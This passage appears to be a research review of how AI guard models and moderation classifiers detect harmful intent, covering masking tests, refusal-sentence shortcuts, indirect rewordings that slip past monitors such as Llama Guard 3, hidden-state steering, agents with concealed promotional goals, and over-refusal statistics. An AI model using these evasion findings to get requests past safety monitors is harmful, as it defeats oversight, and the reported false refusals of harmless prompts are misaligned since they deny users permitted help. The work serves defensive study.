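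Two guards trained on more varied safe answers were much less affected, with rates of 5.6 and 4.9 per cent, close to their control rates. The effect on WildGuard grew as the refusal became more complete. A fragment without any refusal changed no verdicts, a two-word refusal changed 4.6 per cent, and a full sentence changed 21.4 per cent. WildGuard therefore seems to rely on the expression of refusal rather than on one keyword, so masking single words could easily underestimate its use of this shortcut.

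For the internal masking, Feng and colleagues froze the guard and gave each attention head, and each neuron in the small networks between attention steps, a gate that is either open or shut. Let $M$ be the full set of gates. They trained the gates, but not the model's other numbers, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{corr}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(M) + \lambda_{\text{sc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}(1-M) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

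The first term rewards the components with open gates for reproducing the guard's normal behaviour. The second reverses all the gates and rewards the remaining components for reproducing the mistaken verdicts. The third keeps this second group small. After training, the researchers permanently switched off the second group, which made up 0.7 to 8.6 per cent of the components, depending on the guard.

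Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, and for WildGuard it fell from 37.7 to 2.9 per cent. Training used only refusal sentences at the start of an answer, but the rate also fell for sentences in the middle and at the end. The five guards that report refusals still detected genuine ones about as well as before, with F1 changing by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that the shortcut and refusal detection depend on partly different components.

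Some of the improvement may come from the guards calling more answers harmful overall. Average recall on unaltered answers rose from 71.6 to 76.7 per cent while average F1 stayed almost the same, so the guards must have raised more false alarms. For the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, the published recall and F1 imply that precision fell from about 70 to 56 per cent. A guard that calls more answers harmful will change fewer verdicts when someone inserts a refusal, whether or not it has stopped relying on the shortcut.

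### Evidence that models use more than keywords

Tasawong and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that WildGuard simply matches keywords. XSTest contains safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and unsafe counterparts. Safe-associated words made up 29 per cent of its safe prompts and 36 per cent of its unsafe ones, while harm-associated words made up about 13 per cent of both. A guard that relied on these words would have done badly, but WildGuard caught 91.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 98.4 per cent, or about three false alarms on 250 safe prompts.

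The classifier may have used words outside the lists, such as "person", or combined "kill" with its object, as a reader does. It did worse on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts are deliberately difficult. About 60 per cent of the prompts it flagged there were safe.

The results for probes are similarly mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes with a classifier that used only the words of a prompt. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set, where they flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

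*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports a much better result on the same kind of prompt. In six models, a score based on the direction of the hidden states, with no training on labels, perfectly separated harmful prompts from XSTest's safe ones. This result needs a check for differences in style between the two groups, because harmful prompts from another collection may be easy to recognise by their phrasing. Comparing the safe prompts with XSTest's own unsafe prompts would be a stricter test.

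*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a language model can represent intent, though it concerns what a speaker means, not whether a request is harmful. It tested probes on phrasings not seen in training. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.48, about chance, while the probe scored at least 0.98 in the deeper layers. Both versions of each pair had the same ending, and the probe read the hidden state at a token in that ending, so any difference had to come from the earlier context. In the early layers, the probe's score was much lower after the experiment closed off a leak of surface information.

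In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied requests' harmfulness and their use of alarming words separately. Chat models' refusals depended more on harmfulness than on alarming words, although such words did cause the models to refuse some harmless requests. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how strongly each attention head contributes to a chat model's internal signal for refusal. They found heads that kept responding to harmful requests even when the surrounding wording led the model to comply.

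Kwon apparently also wrote the study of speakers' intent, so those two results are not independent. None of these three studies tested a guard model's verdicts. Even if a language model represents intent well, a guard built on it may still learn to rely on "How" or "ignore" if those words are enough to reduce its errors in training.

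## When the surrounding context carries the intent

In question B, all the evidence of intent is in one short sentence. In other texts it comes from a "not", quotation marks, the previous message or who is speaking, and sometimes it isn't in the text at all. The masking test can show different things depending on where that evidence is.

### Grammar

"My brother wants to hurt me. What should I do?" is a request for help. "I want to hurt my brother. What should I do?" states a wish to do harm. The two texts share nearly all their words and differ in who would hurt whom.

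An attention ranking may well put "hurt" first in both texts. Masking it removes any mention of violence, so the test can't show whether the classifier recognised who would hurt whom. Testing that requires leaving "hurt" in place and swapping "I" and "my brother". A classifier that responds only to vocabulary will give both versions about the same score.

Negation needs the same treatment, since masking only "hurt" in "I would never hurt her" leaves open whether "never" affected the score.

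### Quotation, reporting and counterspeech

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "The vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" uses the last phrase to make a claim, while someone who replies "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate" only mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on pairs like this one, using "counterspeech" to mean replies that challenge hateful or false statements. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the statement and reply averaged 3.4 words.

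GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 per cent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, flagged 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech. The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies that it mistook for use, but only 4.5 per cent of those it recognised as mention. Confusing use with mention therefore seems to cause some of the false positives, though some replies may be hard to classify correctly on both tasks.

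GPT-4 erred more often on texts with quotation marks, even though the marks signal mention and should therefore help. Among replies to hate speech, it flagged 28.6 per cent of those with quotation marks and 7.2 per cent of those without. The first figure is weak evidence because it represents two errors in seven texts. For misinformation, the rates were 25.0 and 9.8 per cent. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language.

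Many of the errors disappeared when the prompt explained the distinction between use and mention, gave examples and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. False alarms fell to 1.6 per cent for hate speech and 4.2 per cent for misinformation, but GPT-4 also caught 2.4 percentage points less of the real hate speech and misinformation. So GPT-4, now an old model, could often tell use from mention but did not do so reliably unless prompted to.

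Masking the phrase that the statement and the reply share would not show whether a classifier can tell making a claim from mentioning one. It leaves "The vaccine is …" and "The claim that the vaccine is … is inaccurate", neither of which is misinformation. If a classifier flagged the original reply but passes the masked one, the phrase did cause the false alarm. A lower score for the masked statement would be correct in any case.

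### Implication without a sensitive word

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, separates two degrees of implicit toxicity. People can plainly assert something harmful without toxic words, or they can say one thing and imply another. Readers often disagree about what is implied. When the researchers examined apparent disagreements between annotators, they found that many were defensible alternative readings, so such texts may have no single correct verdict to test a classifier against.

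*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gives a mild example, the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" Human annotators labelled it toxic, but every model missed it. When the prompt explained that the comment was about a Serbian politician who had struggled in an interview, every model flagged it.

The masking test can't explain the original miss, because it depends on a drop in the harm score, which was already low. With the explanation in the prompt, masking "sick" would probably lower the score, but it would also remove the insult.

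### One request in three wordings

Rewording a request without changing what it asks for can test what masking cannot. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used three versions of each: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it in neutral words, and a blunt one that spells it out. One of the three was the original request, and a language model wrote the other two.

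Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing and rated their explicitness from 1 to 10. Karne kept a set only if both models agreed that the intent was the same and the average rating rose by at least two points at each step. One of the models had also written the versions, so the human check matters. Two annotators read 100 of the sets. The first found the request unchanged in 97 sets and the second in all 100. They identified the indirect version in 88 and 83 sets, respectively, but ranked all the versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38 and 33, mostly because they found the direct version more explicit than the blunt one.

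Karne then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. The chat model Gemma 4 refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. The last column below shows how many of these requests got past each monitor in a wording that Gemma answered.

| Monitor | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
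| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |

The attention probe takes Gemma's hidden states as input and learns how much weight to give each token. Karne used it as a monitor, not to choose words for masking, and its weights are not those of any guard. It is still relevant to the masking test because it missed more than half of the indirect versions, even though it could learn to weight any token in the request.

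The rise in flag rates does not come from wording alone. Karne's instructions for the blunt version asked for a mention of the illegality, the victim or the wish to get away with it, all of which are evidence of intent. Some indirect versions present the request as research for a story, and a real novelist might send the same text. A careful reader would therefore also be more certain about the blunt version. But most of the increase came between the indirect and direct versions, and the instructions for the direct version ruled out any statement of malice. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer from Gemma for 86 per cent of the 344 requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. The study therefore controls for what the writer would obtain, which is what matters for blocking an answer, better than it controls for what a reader would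 infer about the writer.

Masking could not have produced these results. An indirect request may contain no word that anyone would put on a list of words to mask, and masking the alarming words of a blunt request leaves gaps and may remove the request itself. Rewording gives the classifier a complete, natural text, but it does not show which words made the difference. It also changes other things, including length. The indirect versions had a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct ones and 32 for the blunt ones.

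### Steering a guard toward bluntness

Karne also looked for the effect of explicitness inside Qwen3Guard. For half of the requests, he averaged the difference between the hidden states of the blunt and indirect versions. This gives a direction $e$ of length one and an average distance $s$. He then took indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered and changed their hidden states in eight layers to

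$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, e$$

where $\alpha = 1$ moves a request as far as the average step from indirect to blunt. The text stayed the same. Qwen3Guard flagged 26 per cent of these requests without the change, 57 per cent at $\alpha = 0.2$, 91 per cent at 0.5 and all of them at 1. Random directions of the same size left the rate between 26 and 28 per cent.

The direction might simply have contained information about harm. To test this, Karne removed the part that lay along the guard's own harm direction (the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts), and the rate still reached 57 per cent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 85 per cent at 1. He also computed a direction from 450 harmless prompts in three wordings, which raised the rate to 70 and 96 per cent. So bluntness itself appears to count as a sign of harm in this guard. But Karne tested only one guard and pushed only harmful requests.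 If the same push also made the guard flag harmless requests, the result would be better evidence of how easily one can force an "unsafe" verdict than of how the guard recognises harm.

### Training on several wordings

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest. Recall below is the share flagged among 105 held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered. The other columns give false alarms on harmless, indirectly worded requests and on XSTest's safe prompts.

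| Training texts | Recall | Indirect harmless flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

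The paper's introduction gives the recall after training as .98 and its abstract as .89. The .98 is for a guard trained on harmful requests in three wordings, along with ordinary harmless prompts. That guard had learned a new shortcut, since it flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests in indirect wording. The .89 is for the guard that also trained on harmless requests in three wordings, and this extra training removed most of those false alarms.

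The fine-tuned guards still overreacted to alarming words. All of them flagged many more of XSTest's safe prompts than the original guard did. Adding safe prompts from OR-Bench to the training data, a common remedy, cut recall to 3.5 per cent for the guard trained on requests in their original wording. This is probably because OR-Bench's safe prompts are often indirect themselves, so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as harmless.

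### Earlier turns in a conversation

"Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but not as a reply to a post asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Many classifiers receive only the reply. Masking "hell" would then lower the score and correctly show that the word mattered, but the classifier had no better evidence, so the remedy is to send it the whole conversation.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often context changes whether people label a comment toxic. Two groups labelled 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion title. With this context, the label changed for 13 comments (5.2 per cent), from harmless to toxic for nine and from toxic to harmless for four. The researchers also trained several classifiers with and without context, using 20,000 comments,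 and found no evidence that context helped.

A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), explains why. In this study, the source of the film example, new annotators saw the previous post when they labelled 10,000 comments from news sites. The share of annotators who found a comment toxic rose for 9.6 per cent of comments and fell for 24.3 per cent. These figures overstate the effect of context, because ten people gave the original labels and five gave the new ones, so a share such as one in ten had to change. When each comment was labelled simply as toxic or not, 94.7 per cent kept the same label.

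Attaching the previous post to Perspective's input reduced its errors only on comments where the two groups of annotators differed by at least 20 percentage points. It had no visible benefit across all comments because so few depended on context. A random sample of comments is therefore a poor test of whether a classifier uses context. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict which comments people would judge differently in context, and the 250 comments it ranked highest included clearly more of them than 250 random comments.

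In this study, context made comments look less toxic more often than not, but in the Wikipedia study it made them look more toxic. The later paper describes the two results as consistent, but the published numbers do not support that. The results may differ because the comments came from different websites.

Later results are also mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that adding generic context often had no effect or hurt performance, while selected context, such as article titles and earlier replies, raised F1 by 2 to 6 points in several studies. In the Balkan study, a short description of the post or video raised recall by 12 points on average. GPT-4.1 missed 708 toxic comments with the description and 962 without it. A model could also raise recall by flagging more comments of every kind, so these gains need checking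 against false alarms.

### Speaker and audience

"Look at these queers" can be affectionate when a gay man posts it under a photo of his friends, and hostile when a stranger does. A classifier that sees only the text must give both posts the same score. Masking "queers" leaves "Look at these …", which is harmless whoever wrote it.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four guards or moderation services, four general language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the community concerned had labelled the slur's use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system agreed reliably with these labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

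The disagreement is hard to interpret for two reasons. The annotators had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Some models may have disagreed because they did not make that assumption. The study also counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although the model can flag a post for other reasons, such as sexual content.

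*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), a position paper, argues that toxicity belongs to an exchange with a particular audience and that context is part of what one is measuring. On this view, no test on isolated text can show whether a classifier recognises toxicity. A weaker conclusion is that such a test works only for text that readers would judge the same way whoever the speaker was.

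### Intent outside the text

A comment like "I switched wallets last month and it's been fine" may be honest or covert promotion, and its wording doesn't show which. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem on social networks for AI agents, where a moderator can question the account. They gave language models hidden instructions that matched one of five intents: honest participation, covert promotion, pushing a political or ideological agenda, drawing out information, and spam. They therefore knew each agent's true intent, which moderation studies usually have to infer.

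Their system, Bot-Mod, first estimates the probability of each intent from the post or comment. It then asks up to three questions. One is about how the agent came to write the post, one asks for details that a moderator can check, and one confidently claims that the agent has an outside goal and invites a correction. After answer $k$ to question $q_k$, the probability of intent $t$ becomes

$$P_k(t) \propto P_{k-1}(t)\,\exp\big(\beta\,[\bar\ell_k(t) - \mu_{q_k}(t)]\big)$$

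Here $\bar\ell_k(t)$ is the average log probability per token that the moderator's language model gives the answer when it plays an agent with intent $t$, $\mu_{q_k}(t)$ is the usual value for answers to that kind of question, and $\beta$ is a weight, fitted at 15.4. Suppose that, based on the post alone, the probability of honest participation is 60 per cent and that of promotion is 40 per cent. If an answer exceeds the usual value by 0.02 for honesty and 0.10 for promotion, it multiplies the odds of promotion by $e^{15.4 \times 0.08}$, or about 3.4, which raises the probability of promotion to 70 per cent.

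The scores below combine two F1 scores, one for distinguishing malicious from benign and one for identifying the type of intent. The unfamiliar communities did not appear in the data used to fit the system.

| Version | Score, familiar communities | Score, unfamiliar communities | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.610 | 0.604 | 6.6% | 12.2% |
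| Same questions, a language model judges the answers | 0.655 | 0.661 | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 9.1% | 7.0% |

Questioning helped more with shorter texts. In familiar communities, it raised the score by 0.177 for comments, which averaged 79 words, and by 0.085 for posts, which averaged 189. When the researchers told the malicious agents to act innocent under questioning, Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them (70.6 per cent, up from 67.2), while the version with a language-model judge caught fewer (52.6 per cent, down from 63.9).

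The agents ran on three small language models. Their hidden goals came from the same five categories that Bot-Mod chooses between, which makes the task easier than real moderation, where human users could also refuse to answer. Still, the content-only result limits what masking can reveal here, because masking words in the post can show what the content-only estimate depends on but cannot recover evidence that only the answers provide.

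### Why the test errs in both directions

The masking test can make a classifier look more dependent on topic words than it is. This happened with Classifier 3 in the earlier example, which needed both "kill" and its context.

The test can also make a classifier look less dependent on vocabulary than it is. Suppose a classifier's log-odds start at −3 and each of ten mildly suspicious words adds 0.6, which brings the log-odds to 3 and the score to 0.95. Masking the two most attended words lowers the log-odds to 1.8 and the score to 0.86. Lowering the score to 0.50 requires masking five words. This classifier only adds up words, yet masking a few of them doesn't change its verdict. A classifier that understood the whole message could produce the same result.

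### Tests that change the context

A tester can instead keep the attended words and mask the context that carries the intent. Removing "The claim that" and "is inaccurate" from the reply about the vaccine leaves the false claim as a grammatical sentence, so the score should rise. If it doesn't, the removed words had little effect on the classifier's verdict. Unlike keeping a single word, this method produces an ordinary text, so readers can agree on the correct verdict.

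In a conversation, a tester can keep a reply the same and change the comment before it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "Great argument!" as a reply to a comment that calls someone stupid. A tester could compare its score there with its score after a polite explanation. The insulting comment may raise the score just because its words are in the input, so the test also needs a control reply, such as "Thanks, I'll read it tomorrow", after both comments. Only a larger rise for "Great argument!" than for the control would suggest that the classifier connects the reply with the comment it answers.

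Matched pairs such as XSTest's change the context within a sentence. Röttger and colleagues added the unsafe versions because a model that complied with everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They treat these prompts mainly as a check on the results for safe prompts, not as a full test of safety. Karne's figures support that caution. The original Qwen3Guard flagged only one of XSTest's 250 safe prompts but missed 60 per cent of the indirect harmful requests. A guard can do very well on harmless prompts with sensitive words and still do badly on harmful prompts with neutral words, so a test set needs both kinds.

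Even a correct verdict on both halves of a pair doesn't prove that a classifier combines a word with its context. Suppose its log-odds start at −4, and "kill" and "neighbour" each add 3:

| | "my neighbour" | "a running process" |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill …" | 2 | −1 |
| "How do I find …" | −1 | −4 |

The classifier flags the question about killing a neighbour (0.88) and passes the one about killing a process (0.27), although it only adds up words. All four questions together reveal this. Let $z(w,c)$ be the log-odds for verb $w$ in context $c$, and let $w'$ and $c'$ be the alternatives. The interaction is

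$$I = [z(w,c) - z(w',c)] - [z(w,c') - z(w',c')]$$

The interaction here is 3 − 3 = 0, because "kill" adds the same amount to the log-odds in both contexts. If the log-odds were 2 for killing a neighbour and −4 for the other three questions, the interaction would be 6, and "kill" would matter only next to "neighbour". A classifier could still have memorised that one combination, so the test has to cover many verbs and objects, including pairs unlikely to appear together in the training data.

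## Masking attended words during training

If a classifier flags questions because they contain "kill", one remedy is to hide the word in some of the training texts, so that the classifier has to learn from the rest. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) developed a training method based on this idea, *MASKER*, which uses a first model's attention to choose the words. They tested it on topic and sentiment classifiers, not on moderation, but they wanted to correct the same reliance on particular words. In their example, a classifier for texts about the company Apple should reject "I ate an apple this morning" and accept a sentence about Tim Cook that never mentions Apple.

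### Keywords, reconstruction and uniform predictions

MASKER starts by training an ordinary classifier, which is expected to rely too much on keywords. Let $a_i$ be the attention that this classifier's read-out position gives to token $i$ of a text $x$. The score of a word $t$ is

$$s(t) = \sum_{x} \frac{1}{n_{t,x}} \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[t_i = t]\,\frac{a_i}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

where $n_{t,x}$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $x$ and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of the attention vector. The formula averages over a word's occurrences within a text and adds up over texts, which favours common words. The highest-scoring words become the keywords, ten for each class, so a classifier with two labels has 20.

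A new classifier then trains on the ordinary task plus two others. For the first, MASKER masks each keyword with probability 0.5 and has the model predict the missing words from the masked text $\tilde x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MKR}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(t_i \mid \tilde x)$$

Here $M$ is the set of masked positions. For the other task, MASKER keeps the keywords and masks every other token with probability 0.9. The resulting text $\hat x$ has lost most of its context, so the loss pushes the prediction towards the uniform distribution $U$, which gives all $C$ classes the same probability:

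$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MER}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat x)\big) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{p(c \mid \hat x)}$$

With two labels, the penalty for such a text is 0.51 if the harm score is 0.9 and zero if the score is 0.5. The full loss adds both terms to the usual classification loss, with weights of 0.001 or less.

For question B, the reconstruction task would show the model "How do I ▢ my neighbour without getting caught?" and ask it to predict "kill". Moon and colleagues also tried a simpler version that gave masked texts their original label, but it performed worse. For moderation, the simpler version would have another drawback, because a masked text may no longer support its label. Reconstruction avoids this problem because the missing word is "kill" regardless of how the masked text should be classified.

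The uniform target suits moderation less well than topic classification. A topic classifier that sees only the word "apple" should be unsure, but a moderation classifier that sees only "kill" should give a low score, because that text is harmless. If training pushes the score towards 0.5, any operator with a lower threshold would block the text.

### Gains on unfamiliar texts

Moon and colleagues first tested whether a classifier is less confident about texts that belong to none of its classes. They trained BERT on newsgroup posts, then tested it on a mix of newsgroup posts and sentences from film reviews. MASKER raised the AUROC for telling the two apart by confidence from 87.0 to 98.6 per cent. Over ten such pairs of datasets, the gains for BERT ranged from about 2 to 12 points, and accuracy on the original task hardly changed.

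Part of this gain comes from a change in scoring rather than from masking. The MASKER classifiers give each class its own yes-or-no score, so they can reject every class. On Amazon product reviews, that change alone raised BERT's AUROC from 78.5 to 80.6 per cent, and the full method raised it to 85.5 per cent.

The other test measured how well sentiment classifiers trained on one kind of review worked on another. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Sentences" are short extracts from film reviews, and the middle columns show results with only one of the two extra tasks.

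| Trained on → tested on | BERT | Random words, reconstruction | Random words, uniform | Attended words, reconstruction | Attended words, uniform | Attended words, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food → sentences | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Food → long film reviews | 77.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 82.1 | 85.6 |
| Long film reviews → sentences | 85.9 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
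| Long film reviews → food | 92.9 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Sentences → long film reviews | 85.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| Sentences → food | 87.6 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 89.2 |

The full method beat ordinary BERT in every row. The paper's text gives 75.6 per cent as the starting point for the largest gain, but that is the score with reconstruction alone. The evidence for choosing the words by attention is weaker. With only one extra task, both classifiers trained on food reviews did better with random keywords than with attended ones, and random keywords produced most of the gain. Attended words were clearly better for reconstruction when the training texts were sentences. These results suggest that masking of almost any kind sometimes produces much of the gain, although Moon and colleagues call the choice of keywords crucial.

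They also tried a more direct remedy, training the attention weights to be uniform. This harmed accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar texts, though they give no figures. One likely reason is that keywords are often good evidence, so a classifier needs to attend to them.

### Keywords from dense clusters

A single keyword list for the whole dataset can miss words that matter only in one part of it. This is a problem for misinformation, which comes in short campaigns with their own vocabulary, such as "5G" or "ivermectin" during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Continuously Reliable Detection of New-Normal Misinformation* (Suprem, Ferreira and Pu, 2023) therefore applies MASKER's approach only where training texts lie close together.

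The UFIT method fine-tunes a classifier, then clusters its internal representations of the training texts within each class. From each dense cluster, it takes the word with the highest final-layer attention as a keyword. It takes no keywords from sparse regions, on the reasoning that a classifier is less likely to overfit there. The model retrains on texts with these keywords masked, along with enough random words to reach 15 per cent, and then learns the classification task with versions of both MASKER losses. A further loss smooths the representations within each cluster, because masking strong keywords can leave gaps there.

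Suprem and colleagues trained models on each of five COVID-19 datasets and tested them on the other datasets in the same collection. Accuracy averaged 71 per cent with UFIT and 57 per cent with MASKER. Two of the five MASKER models did no better than a model without fine-tuning, which reached 55 per cent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the local keywords from that of the smoothing. In moderation, the aim would be to find "kill" among threats and a drug's street name among sales posts, even if the street name is too rare to appear on a keyword list for the whole dataset.

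### Attention trained towards words people marked

Instead of hiding words, one can train the model to attend to the right ones. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used a dataset of 20,148 social media posts in which annotators had marked the words behind their labels. They added a loss to BERT's training,

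$$\ell = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j} - r_i\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $r_i$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked token $i$ and 0 otherwise. The attention shares have to sum to one, so the loss is lowest when the marked words share the attention equally. The loss applies to offensive and hateful posts only, and to one attention head out of BERT's 144.

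The attention in that head then matched the marked words much better. The F1 score for the overlap was 0.651, compared with 0.497 for an ordinary BERT from an earlier study. The faithfulness scores were mixed:

| Model | Removal drop | Keep-only drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with supervised attention | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Keeping only the attended words preserved the score slightly better than in ordinary BERT, and raised it a little above the full post's score. But masking those words lowered the score slightly less than in ordinary BERT, so the model depended on them no more than ordinary BERT did. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the new explanations as more faithful, but only the result from keeping the attended words supports this.

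Other results suggest that the trained head has little influence on the model's classifications. Classification hardly changed whichever head in layers 6 to 11 was trained. Raising the weight of the new loss from 0 to 100 increased the overlap with marked words from 0.122 to 0.678 but also barely changed classification. The model may have learned to attend to the marked words in one head while using the other 143 as before.

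Marked words may also be a poor target for training attention when a text implies its intent. One hateful post in the study compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation", all of which could appear in a harmless text. The comparison makes the post hateful. Supervised attention raised the model's probability that the post was hate speech from 7 to 39 per cent, but the model still labelled it "offensive".

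A Portuguese example from the same study went better. For "It could only be a woman driving like that", the model put about half its attention on the words for "like that" and only 0.11 on "woman". People can evidently mark the words that carry an implication when they form a short phrase. In the burglar's question about getting into a neighbour's flat while she is away, nearly every word contributes, so marking those words gives the model very little information.

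### Harmless texts built around sensitive words

Matched pairs train the verdict directly, without specifying which words the model should attend to. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used them in *DeShortcut-Align* to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These are chat models, so their verdict is whether to refuse a request.

They began with harmful requests that the model refuses and masked one token at a time. If $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the refusal and $x^{(i)}$ is the request with token $i$ masked, that token's sensitivity is

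$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p(y_t \mid x^{(i)}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\right|$$

with the model's written reasoning held fixed. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request around the most sensitive tokens, at most 15 for each harmful request. For question B, these might be "kill", "neighbour" and "caught", and the counterpart might be "What mistakes get people caught after they kill a neighbour?" A model that refuses whenever it sees these words would now be wrong on half of the pair. Li and Liu retrained InjecGuard on a similar principle, with harmless texts written around flagged tokens.

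Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmful requests and their counterparts to compare several ways of choosing which words to mask. They averaged false refusals over 100 harmless prompts from each of three test sets, including XSTest.

| Words chosen by | False refusals | Harmful requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| No counterparts | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| Random choice | 35.3% | 80.2% |
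| Gradients | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| Attention rollout | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| Masking | 28.0% | 85.9% |

Random words again gave a good part of the improvement but reduced safety more. Masking did better than attention, though most of its lead came from one test set, where false refusals were 8 per cent with masking and 19 per cent with attention. On the other two sets, the two methods were within two points of each other.

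With reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them, the complete method lowered false refusals from 74.3 to 31.0 per cent. Resistance to harmful requests fell only from 99.9 to 97.1 per cent. The same model had wrongly refused 1.7 per cent of harmless prompts before any safety training, so the method reversed most of the increase in false refusals, but a good deal of it remained.

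### Training on stated intents

Another approach is to have the classifier state the writer's intent before it gives a verdict. Ferrao and colleagues created the AIMS dataset for this purpose, asking annotators to describe each user's goal in one sentence. It has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, chosen because other classifiers had given them harm probabilities between 0.35 and 0.65.

The simplest comparison used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Its average F1 on two validation sets was 0.668 when fine-tuned to output only the label and 0.750 when fine-tuned to write the intent and then the label. The table shows F1 on harmful prompts for further kinds of training on the same model, and its average covers five benchmarks.

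| Training | XSTest | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.516 | 0.762 | 0.749 |
| Intent, then label | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.856 | 0.792 |
| The same, then preference training against intents that led to wrong labels | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label | 0.904 | 0.685 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for label and intent | 0.958 | 0.743 | 0.863 | 0.836 |

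In the last row, a language model compared each stated intent with the human one, and a poor match reduced the reward. The result beat GPT-5.4 without extra training (0.815) and the best dedicated guard in the comparison (0.809). The intent reward helped most on XSTest and ToxicChat and slightly lowered the score on WildGuardTest. The preference-training result is less reliable because it comes from the best of ten runs on validation data, and the average over all ten was 0.795.

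Some of the benefit of AIMS comes from better labels. The annotators disagreed with the original harm labels on about 27 per cent of prompts. In one controlled comparison, replacing the old labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the intents raised it to 0.822.

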